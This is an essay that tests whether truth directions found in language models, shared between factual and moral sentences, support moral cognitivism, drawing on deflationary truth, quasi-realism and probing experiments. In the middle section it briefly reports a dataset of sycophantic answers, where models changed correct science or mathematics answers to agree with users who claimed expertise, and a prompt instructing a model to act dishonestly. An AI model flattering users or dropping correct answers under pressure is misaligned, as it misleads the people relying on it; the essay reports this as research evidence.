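# Do shared representations of moral and factual claims in language models support moral cognitivism? Deflationary truth, quasi-realism and the evidence

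## The inference from shared representations to moral belief

"Paris is in France" states a fact, and anyone who accepts it has a belief about geography. "Lying to a jury is wrong" has much the same grammar, but philosophers have disagreed for about a century about what state of mind accepting it involves. Some hold that it is a belief like the one about Paris, but on a different subject, while others hold that it is closer to disapproval or a resolve not to lie. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true, rather than which ones to accept.

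Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have brought a new kind of evidence into this dispute. Researchers can record the numbers inside a model while it reads a sentence, and they have found patterns there that separate true factual sentences from false ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that some of these patterns also separate descriptions of ethical conduct from descriptions of unethical conduct. It is tempting to conclude that moral judgments are beliefs. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

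1. A language model handles "Paris is in France" and "Lying to a jury is wrong" with the same internal machinery.
2. That machinery carries belief. When it marks "Paris is in France" as true, the model believes that Paris is in France.
3. So when it marks "Lying to a jury is wrong" as true, the model believes that lying to a jury is wrong, and its moral judgments are beliefs.

Experiments can test premise 1, but premise 2 is partly philosophical. The argument also needs the shared machinery to be specific to belief. That machinery might instead mark any sentence the model is ready to assert, whether or not the assertion expresses a belief, much as a person may nod in agreement with both factual and moral claims. The conclusion is also limited to the model. Extending it to people requires the further assumption that the model's handling of moral sentences mirrors the minds of the people whose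 text it learned from.

### The positions in dispute

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs and that moral sentences state how things are. Noncognitivism is the view that moral judgments are fundamentally attitudes such as approval, desire or planning, rather than beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes two noncognitivist claims, first that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions, and second that the states of mind they express are not beliefs. Most noncognitivists accept both, though current ones often soften them. The inference from language models is meant to count against the second claim.

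Emotivism, the early form of noncognitivism, holds that moral sentences express or arouse feelings and are neither true nor false. A. J. Ayer, its best-known defender, treated "Lying is wrong" as equivalent to "Lying!!", with the exclamation marks expressing a special kind of disapproval. C. L. Stevenson distinguished expressing or arousing a feeling from reporting one. The distinction matters because people disagree about torture, and they would not contradict each other if they were only reporting their own attitudes to it.

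Expressivism is a later and more ambitious form of non-cognitivism than emotivism. Emotivists had mostly explained how moral sentences do not get their meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains that expressivists add a positive account, in which a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude it expresses. Allan Gibbard, who developed expressivism most systematically, first took that attitude to be the acceptance of norms and later a state of planning, similar to intending.

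Cognitivists disagree among themselves too. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true because of moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Error theorists agree that moral judgments are beliefs but think that every judgment calling something right, wrong, good or bad is false, because there are no moral facts. Subjectivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs about what some person or group approves of.

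| View | Are moral judgments beliefs? | Are any positive moral claims true? | What makes them true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Yes | Facts independent of attitudes |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes | Someone's approval |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Emotivism | No | No, and none is false | Nothing |
| Expressivism with thin truth | Not at bottom | Yes, in a thin sense | No substantial property |

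The views in the top three rows all accept moral belief, but only one of them is realist. So the inference could succeed and still leave moral facts in doubt. An error theorist could grant that a model believes that lying to a jury is wrong, but hold that the belief is false. A subjectivist could also grant it, but hold that the model believes that people disapprove of lying to juries, which is a natural reading for a system that learned from what people wrote.

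### What makes a state a belief

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is at fault if it does not match the world, whereas a desire that does not match the world calls for its owner to change the world. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket differs from the shopper's list, the shopper has made the mistake, but if it differs from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

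The distinction matters to ethics because of a claim that goes back to David Hume, that no belief, even one about what is best to do, can move a person to act without a desire. According to *Direction of Fit* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, some philosophers use the distinction to argue for this claim. If the claim is true and moral judgments move people by themselves, then moral judgments are not just beliefs. Much of the appeal of noncognitivism comes from this argument, which does not depend on the surface form of moral sentences.

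Turning the metaphor into a test is harder. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that beliefs and desires react differently to contrary appearances. When a door appears to be open, someone who believed it was shut tends to lose that belief, while someone who wants it shut tends to keep the desire and shut the door. Sobel and Copp object that when a driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road, the appearance has no tendency to change the driver's belief that the road is dry, because the driver doesn't trust it. They also describe a fan who stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing, although on Smith's account the desire should last. Replacing the appearance with a contrary belief could repair the test, but the account would then use belief to explain belief.

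Another approach is to say that beliefs *ought* to match the world, whether or not they do. Sobel and Copp reply that this assumes a prior difference between states that can be true and states that can only be satisfied, which is what the notion of fit was supposed to explain. Their objection also applies to the inference about models, because evidence that a state inside a model is related to truth shows that it is a belief only if "true" is already understood in a sense that cannot apply to attitudes such as disapproval. The loose picture of fit is still useful for asking whether evidence changes a state or whether the state drives choices, but a moral state may well do both.

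### Reading truth from a model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer alters the numbers, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute how likely each possible next token is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that, given the text "New Orleans is in", assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

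A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. One can therefore picture a sentence at a given layer as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off these points. Researchers feed the model many sentences already labelled true or false, and save the activation at the full stop, where information from the whole sentence has had a chance to collect. They then fit one weight to each number, so that

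P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, w is the list of weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define the truth direction: the further a sentence lies along w, the more confident the probe is that it is true. The probe sits outside the model and never sees the text.

A probe that does well on the kind of sentence it was trained on may have learned something narrower than truth. Researchers therefore test for transfer by training a probe on one set of sentences and trying it on another. They often score the result by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score near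 0 means the probe almost always scores the false sentence higher.

Some probes do classify statements backwards. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and got almost perfect scores on that type from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. They had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A single direction worked for both types only in the middle layers.

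The idea of a truth direction that holds across subjects comes mostly from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Other groups had already trained truth probes, but some of those failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about city locations, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that each can be true or false.

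They also tested whether the probes were only detecting likely text. In negated city sentences, the likely completion can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likelihood and truth diverge.

Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing the activations would change the model's answers. Using sentences about cities, they found the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, then shifted false statements about Spanish words along it. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a real truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the shift scored 0.85, and the reverse shift, from true to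 false, scored 0.97. A direction from logistic regression, the more usual method, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the sentences about equally well. A probe can evidently detect truth along a direction that the model itself makes little use of.

None of this work was about morality, and Marks and Tegmark used "truth" to mean only the truth of factual statements. They acknowledge that uncontroversial examples cannot distinguish truth from common belief. We can check the label on the Paris claim against a map, but the label on the jury claim usually records what most people accept.

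Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that uses only strings of letters and words. That classifier already scores 0.97 to 0.99 within the number datasets, so a high probe score there means little. But its score drops to 0.49 when it is moved from numbers to Spanish words, while the original probes reach 0.97, so the central claim about transfer survives. Transfer is more limited when the task changes. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly where the model only has to recall facts, and that they are sensitive to the instructions in the prompt. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the directions for different kinds of task are almost at right angles to one another. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specialised directions coexist,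 so a failed transfer does not prove that nothing is shared. Sharing "the same internal machinery", as premise 1 puts it, is therefore a matter of degree, even among non-moral sentences.

### From a truth direction to a belief

Suppose a model has a direction along which true and false sentences separate. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements that such a representation should meet, each to some degree, before it is helpful to call it belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for sentences about cities as for sentences about numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output.

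Overlap with moral sentences is a gain in uniformity only if the model has beliefs about morality, which is the point at issue. If moral judgments are attitudes rather than beliefs, a direction that covers both morality and geography is broader than belief, and the overlap counts against calling it belief.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that a state can carry information about the world without being a belief. Imagining that it is raining and believing that it is raining both represent rain, but only the belief is incorrect if there is no rain. A probe can show that a state varies with the truth of sentences, but it cannot determine from activations alone whether that state is subject to a standard of correctness.

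Behavioural evidence offers some support for premise 2 without relying on probes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models the same question in 16 ways, sometimes as a request for a probability and sometimes as a bet or a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. This is a good reason to speak of such models as having beliefs about the study's questions, which all had factual answers and concerned kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the outcomes of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether a single degree of belief would also predict a model's moral answers, or whether it is linked to a truth direction.

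### The reply from thin truth

The inference faces a further objection even if both premises are granted. Suppose a deflationary account of truth is right, so that calling a sentence true does little more than assert it again. Anyone who accepts "Lying to a jury is wrong" may then also call it true, whether the acceptance is a belief or an attitude. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism aims to explain and justify all our talk of moral truth, belief and fact from an expressivist starting point. If it succeeds, people will assert, deny, question and argue about moral sentences much as they do about factual ones, and will call both kinds true or false. A model trained on their text encounters the same patterns of use in both, so it would plausibly develop shared representations for them. Cognitivists and expressivists would then both expect the overlap, so finding it does little to favour either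 view.

No single author appears to have made this reply in full. Its parts come from separate literatures, on truth, on expressivism and on the internals of language models, and the assembly here is new. Judging it takes several steps:

1. Check which sentences the experiments used and what kind of overlap they measured.
2. Derive what a deflationary theory of truth predicts about a model's representations, if it predicts anything.
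3. Derive what quasi-realism predicts, given how it explains moral talk.
4. Find what difference remains between cognitivism and expressivism once both sides speak of moral truth and moral belief.
5. Weigh how much likelier the overlap is on one theory than on the other.
6. Test whether a model's moral verdicts shift with its preferences in a way that its factual verdicts do not.
7. Decide whether the results describe the model's own judgments or those of the people whose text it learned from.

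## Checking what kind of overlap was measured

A probe trained on sentences about cities could work on moral sentences for two reasons. The model may accept some moral sentences and reject others, and represent that acceptance in the same way as for sentences about cities. Or it may represent some things as good and others as bad, and represent true sentences as good. Only an overlap in acceptance bears directly on premise 1, which concerns a model that marks "Lying to a jury is wrong" as true. In much of the published evidence, the test sentences that a model accepts may also be the ones it represents as good, so their wording matters as much as the probe's scores.

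### Four sentences that pull assent and valence apart

Assent is a model's acceptance of a sentence. Valence is how good or bad something is, and a moral sentence has two places for it: the act it describes and the predicate, the word it applies to that act. "Lying to the jury is wrong" earns assent although both the act and the word are negative. Adding three variations gives a small test set:

| Sentence | Assent | Valence of the predicate | Valence of the act |
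|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the jury is wrong | + | − | − |
| Lying to the jury is fine | − | + | − |
| Telling the jury the truth is right | + | + | + |
| Telling the jury the truth is wrong | − | − | + |

The assent column supposes that the model shares the ordinary view of lying to juries, which a researcher could check by asking it.

If we read each column as a list of +1s and −1s, two columns are orthogonal, and so uncorrelated, when their row-by-row products add up to zero:

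- assent and predicate: −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0
- assent and act: −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0
- predicate and act: +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0

A probe that responds only to the badness of lying will therefore do no better than chance at picking out the acceptable sentences. The same is true of a probe that adds the valences of the predicate and the act. If the predicate has weight a and the act has weight b, the acceptable sentences score −(a + b) and a + b, while the unacceptable ones score a − b and −(a − b). For every pair in which the acceptable sentence scores higher than the unacceptable one, there is another in which it scores lower, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

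The design has a gap, though, because the assent column is the product of the predicate and act columns. In these four sentences, a verdict is acceptable exactly when the word and the act match in valence, so a probe trained on such items might learn only to detect the match. Training the probe on factual sentences instead mostly solves this problem, since a sentence like "Paris is in France" has no valence to match. But the probe could still have learned which words tend to occur together, such as "Paris" and "France" or "lying" and "wrong". The design would therefore also need Marks and Tegmark's check against likely text, and many more acts than one.

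### How the ethical items were worded

Ying and colleagues' study is the closest so far to a direct test of premise 1. They compared five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They used Google's Gemini-3-Pro to generate about 1,200 statements of each non-ethical kind, half of them true, and removed poor ones by hand. They took the ethical statements from ETHICS, an older collection of descriptions of everyday conduct with moral labels, using 4,000 of its short items.

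The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, and were repeated on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Probes scored above 0.95 AUROC within each of the five kinds of truth. Probes trained on any one kind also transferred well to the other four. For example, the score from definitional to empirical statements was 0.99. The paper's text includes ethical truth in this result and does not report weaker transfer for it.

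Transfer did fail elsewhere. One dataset tested for sycophancy, with cases where the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting this. In another dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on that dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds, well below chance. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset. Sycophantic answers about physics concern plain matters of fact, so the distinction between fact and value doesn't explain which material shares a direction and which doesn't.

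The meaning of the ethical score depends on the text the model was given. The main text of the paper describes ethical truths as behaviour generally recognized as ethical, and gives the example "I told the jury the correct information". If that description is right, the items contain no moral words, and a probe that sorts them has sorted good acts from bad ones. In the appendix, however, the user describes an act and the assistant replies either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." Ying and colleagues took activations from these replies, which are moral sentences.

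They do not state how they paired replies with acts, and the meaning of the result turns on it:

| Pairing | What the label tracks |
|---|---|
| Each act appears with both replies, and the label records whether the reply is correct | Assent alone |
| The same reply follows every act | Assent and the valence of the act, which cannot be told apart |
| Each act appears only with its correct reply | The valence of the predicate and of the act; every reply is true, so assent never varies |

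The pairing in the top row would be a large-scale version of the four-sentence design, with "not wrong" in place of "fine" and "right". Transfer from factual sentences would then be transfer to moral assent, which is what premise 1 requires. This pairing best fits the paper's description of true and false items in every domain, but the main text's definition of ethical truth suggests that the labels follow the acts. Ying and colleagues have released their code, so checking it would settle the question. Until someone does, the safe reading is that factual probes transfer to something in moral verdicts that could be assent, the goodness of the act, or a mixture of the two.

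### Shared and separate directions in one model

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. By this measure most of Ying and colleagues' truth directions look unrelated, even those of kinds that transfer almost perfectly. They propose a version that takes account of how the activations are spread out:

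cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. In a made-up two-dimensional example, activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the probes are a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because activations hardly vary along the dimension where the probes differ, so that dimension hardly affects any classification. Real activations are similarly uneven. In the 70-billion-parameter model they have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 100.

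The weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), against 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is algebraically the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test sentences. If one probe sorts those sentences almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with it will sort them well too. The measure is therefore largely a redescription of transfer and does little to explain it. It also depends on the choice of sentences. The scores from a probe for assent and a probe for the goodness of acts could correlate perfectly on a set of first-person confessions and not at all on the four jury sentences.

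The experiments in which Ying and colleagues deleted directions are more informative. They trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on the remainder, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked in every domain, and the first had an accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a benchmark about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own domain but fell to near chance on the others. This is their main evidence that general and specialised directions coexist.

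Other directions are shared by some domains but not all. In a further experiment, they erased whatever linearly predicted truth in a single domain and then retrained probes on the rest. Each new probe still worked in the domain it was trained on, but it transferred to only some of the others. A mathematical model fitted to these results put most of the weight on directions that three to six domains share, such as a set common to ethical, definitional and logical truth. A noncognitivist cannot treat the directions specific to ethics as the distinctive mark of an attitude, because each factual domain has its own directions too.

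The remaining experiment tested whether the model uses these directions. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. They then shifted the model's activations along a truth direction and measured the change in log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised it slightly, by 0.05 on average, mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but had a larger effect on the wrong one. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, so a probe can find it even though the model does not use it. Another is that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would worsen results on a test of factual knowledge.

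This makes the inference to moral belief harder to defend, because the broad direction is the one that would link morality with geography. Herrmann and Levinstein require, among other things, that a belief-like state be used to produce output, and on this evidence the broad direction fails that requirement. However, the effects are small and the questions were all factual, so the experiment does not show what steers a moral verdict.

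### An axis for the good and the true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide stronger causal evidence in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They began with opinions instead of facts, showing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asking it to answer A for support or B for oppose, or to give a rating from 0 to 9. They extracted the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most, from a roughly balanced subset of the answers. At layer 28, this component accounted for 26.3 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

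Lu and colleagues then built two more axes, one from asking the model whether single words were positive or negative, and the other from asking whether claims such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong. When they projected activations from the word task onto the opinion axis and the word axis, the two sets of projections correlated at 0.96. The same comparison for the alphabet task gave a correlation of 0.995. They named the opinion axis the valence-assent axis because it seemed to capture both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

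The axes are less alike than those correlations suggest. When the axes were compared directly, the opinion axis correlated at only 0.56 with the word axis and 0.64 with the alphabet axis. Across eight models, these direct correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for words and from 0.38 to 0.80 for the alphabet. The gap between the projection correlations and the direct ones has the same source as the gap between the two cosines, because a correlation between projections is a weighted cosine. When a task sorts items into two well-separated groups, any two axes that both separate the groups will give highly correlated scores, however much the axes differ otherwise.

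The alphabet task also confounded assent with valence. The model had to reply "right" or "wrong", so accepting a claim meant preparing to produce a positive word. The opinion statements have a similar problem, because to support a proposal is to count it as good. Lu and colleagues found that in most of the eight models the opinion axis tracked the model's own answers about the alphabet better than it tracked the correct ones. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, it predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 1.00 and the truth with only 0.71. This is some evidence that the axis tracks assent rather than truth, but it doesn't separate assent from the valence of the answer word.

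The steering results are harder to explain away. Pushing activations along the opinion axis made the model rate news headlines as more positive, even though the answers in that task were the neutral letters M and N. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between words such as "banana" and "apple". It also changed factual answers and the reasoning leading to them. When steered toward agreeing that "ice" comes before "house", models would state that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet and infer the conclusion from that. When asked whether more than 20 percent of Americans have passports, they gave different statistics depending on the direction of steering.

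A direction learned from opinions about policy thus has real influence over factual judgment, which goes further than anything in Ying and colleagues' steering experiment. But the same push also affects choices between pleasant and unpleasant words, where there is no claim to accept or reject. The four jury sentences would help here. If the axis carries assent, a push in the positive direction should make a model readier to agree that lying to the jury is wrong. If it carries the valence of acts, the same push should make the model more lenient about lying, and so less ready to agree. (Whether a model's verdicts depend on what it prefers is a separate issue, which experiments on preference vectors and on a shared evaluation circuit address more directly.)

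### When the goodness of an act leaks into other judgments

Valence is a possible rival explanation, even though grammar, price and truth have little to do with whether an act is good. People judge these things separately. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 descriptions of acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and produced four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A second set kept the grammar intact and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch.

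Morality affected the grammar ratings of many models. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in poor villages. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of morality. Grammar did not affect the models' moral ratings, which matched human ones almost perfectly. The closed commercial models kept grammar separate, but morality still affected some of their price estimates. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates correlated at 0.46 with human moral ratings of the acts in the scene.

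Cho and colleagues found the same pattern inside the models. They obtained a morality direction by subtracting the average activation for bad acts from the average for good ones, and did the same for grammar and price. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the positions of sentences along the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. When they reversed each activation's component along the morality direction, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Deleting the component had no reliable effect, and they could not determine why. Models without instruction training also showed the overlap, which suggests that it begins with training on ordinary text, where "good" is applied to deeds, sentences and watches.

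These sentences don't call any act right or wrong, so the morality direction measures the valence of acts. The study didn't test factual truth either, but it shows that the valence of a described act can affect a judgment to which it is irrelevant, in the same families of models that researchers use for truth probes. If badness can make a model represent a sentence as ungrammatical, it may also make a probe classify a sentence as false. The result also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the link between morality and price was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, so an experiment on a single layer could report either a positive or a negative link.

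Some work on morality in language models measures topic rather than assent or valence. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six probes for the kinds of moral concern that moral foundations theory distinguishes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions were related but not identical. A probe for fairness detects whether fairness is the topic, and "Lying to the jury is wrong" has the same topic as "Lying to the jury is fine".

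### What changes when the prompt changes

Even if the items separate assent from valence, the question put to the model can change the result. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences presented alone and on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles. They measured this with the ordinary cosine, which can make related directions look unrelated, but probes trained on the plain sentences also performed much worse on the prompted ones, at least in certain layers. Probes trained with differently worded prompts, by contrast, pointed in much the same direction.

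Asking the model for an evaluation also made probes transfer better between different tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple factual statements when the model read the sentences without a question. With a question, they scored 0.96 on average. Poulis and colleagues used no moral items, but some of the overlap between moral and factual judgments may likewise come from asking for a verdict on both, since the model then has to prepare the same kind of answer. All of Lu and colleagues' tasks asked for a judgment or a choice. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the factual statements were replies to "Please tell me a fact", while the moral verdicts were replies to a described act. The transfer is more impressive because it survived this change of prompt, provided that what transferred was assent.

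A prompt can also change what counts as a correct sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from agreement with information given in the prompt, which can require following a false statement. A point of view can have a similar effect. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained one set of probes on uncontroversial facts and another on 8,000 first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and applied the unchanged probes to contested material.

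The outputs of both the moral and the factual probes changed with the political prompt. For conduct that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent under the liberal prompt, depending on the type of probe, and between 67 and 97 percent under the conservative one. The probability that factual claims liberals tend to endorse were true fell well below 50 percent under the conservative prompt. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial items in almost all cases. The morality probe again classifies acts, so it measures their valence. It cannot be measuring a fixed tone of the words, because the classification changed while the words stayed the same. It seems to measure how the act looks from the point of view the model has adopted.

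Truth and morality probes that respond to a persona in the same way might still rely on unrelated directions. Kozlowski and colleagues trained them separately, and similar responses are weaker evidence of overlap than transfer from one to the other. A cleaner test would train a probe on sentences about cities and apply it to many sets of sentences like the four about the jury. It would use identical prompts for both kinds of sentence, with and without a request to evaluate, and test every layer. It could also allow for a third answer, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) does with probes that can label a statement neither true nor false. An AUROC near 0.5 on the moral sentences would suggest that earlier transfer came from valence. A score close to the one for cities would be good evidence that the model represents assent to both in a common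 way.

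## Deriving what a deflationary theory of truth predicts

Suppose a probe trained on sentences about cities sorted the four jury sentences correctly. How much this should trouble a noncognitivist depends partly on what truth is. If a true sentence is one that matches reality, and moral sentences only express attitudes, then a direction that marks truth inside a model should not distinguish between moral sentences. But deflationists think that calling a sentence true is little more than accepting it, and people often accept moral sentences.

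### The truth schema and its moral instances

Deflationary theories start from a pattern called the truth schema:

The claim that p is true if and only if p.

Any declarative sentence can take the place of p. One instance is "The claim that Paris is in France is true if and only if Paris is in France", and another is "The claim that lying to the jury is wrong is true if and only if lying to the jury is wrong". *Minimalism and Expressivism*, a paper on whether expressivists can accept deflationary truth, gives an instance about the claim that great inequalities of wealth are unjust.

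Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, counts the schema among the few points about truth on which most people could agree. A correspondence theorist, who takes truth to be agreement with the facts, accepts the instance about Paris and then tries to explain why it holds. Deflationists think there is nothing further to explain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) puts it, the instances of the schema exhaust the notion of truth.

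Frank Ramsey defended an early version of deflationism in 1927. His example was the murder of Caesar: someone who calls it true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that the murder happened. Ayer argued similarly in 1935 that to say it is true that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is just to say that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and that "true" and "false" only mark assertion and denial. This view is called the redundancy theory because it holds that the word "true" adds nothing to what a speaker says.

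Ramsey also saw that the theory has difficulty with "He is always right". This does not repeat any particular sentence, so we cannot simply delete the reference to truth. The same goes for "Everything she said about the trial is true". Someone who says this may not remember all the testimony but wants to accept all of it: if she said that the clerk was late, then the clerk was late; if she said that the lawyer lied, then the lawyer lied; and so on. A logician could write "For every p, if she said that p, then p", but English has no ordinary pronoun that can stand in for a sentence there. The word "true" solves this problem because, given the schema, we can refer to each thing she said as "it" and say that it is true.

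W. V. O. Quine put this use at the centre of the theory in 1970. Calling the sentence "Snow is white" true is calling snow white, so the word "true" cancels the quotation marks, and Quine called it a device of disquotation. Horwich's version, minimalism, stays closer to tradition. It treats truth as a property, which belongs to propositions (the claims that sentences express) rather than to sentences. But its theory of that property consists only of the instances of the schema, one axiom for each proposition.

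The need to generalise gives us a reason to apply "true" to moral sentences as well. If the witness also said that lying to the jury was wrong, anyone who says that everything she said is true has accepted that too. We could not endorse her whole testimony with a word that covered only her factual claims.

Deflationists who allow that truth is a property usually call it a thin one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first and physics explains the second, but on this view no single explanation accounts for why both are true. By contrast, common ancestry explains why each mammal is a mammal.

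### From the schema to a shared mechanism

The schema concerns a word, so it takes several steps to get from there to the inside of a language model:

1. The schema covers any declarative sentence, including moral ones.
2. People accordingly call moral sentences true when they accept them and false when they reject them. They also negate them, put them after "if", and report that other people believe them.
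3. The text they write has these patterns. After "Lying to the jury is wrong", a writer who agrees may go on with "That's true" and one who disagrees with "No, it isn't", just as after "Paris is in France".
4. To predict such text well, a model has to estimate whether the writer accepts the sentence.
5. One mechanism for all subjects is more economical than a separate one for each, so training tends to produce a shared representation of assent.

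Deflationism supplies the first step, and anyone can check the claims about usage by listening to people argue. But the claim about economy is an empirical hypothesis about how neural networks learn, and nothing in the theory of truth supports it. A model could conform to every axiom on Horwich's list while using unrelated mechanisms for moral and factual axioms. A shared word doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. "Right" appears in both "turn right" and "that's right", and we would not expect a model to represent the two in the same way.

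An objection to Horwich gives the bridge a little support. Any proof uses a finite number of premises, so the separate instances of the schema cannot prove a generalisation such as "Every claim of the form 'if p, then p' is true". Yet anyone who understands "true" can see that the generalisation holds, so critics conclude that understanding the word takes more than the list of instances. A model likewise needs something general to handle "true" after sentences that are new to it. That is a reason to expect a mechanism that extends beyond memorised cases, though it might not cover moral claims.

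A moral realist who holds a correspondence theory also accepts the schema for moral sentences, and can derive the same prediction by the same steps. Finding the overlap would therefore not support deflationism over its rivals. Deflationism adds that people could use "true" in this way even if moral sentences did not describe anything.

### How training could produce a truth direction

The best available test of the bridge comes from work on why truth directions form. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sentences tend to appear near others with the same truth value. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the claim about the moon as false can therefore better predict what comes next.

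They tested the idea in an artificial language whose texts have only four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An English equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris; nationality of Churchill, British". The program that generates the texts makes both attributes correct with probability ρ and otherwise picks both at random.

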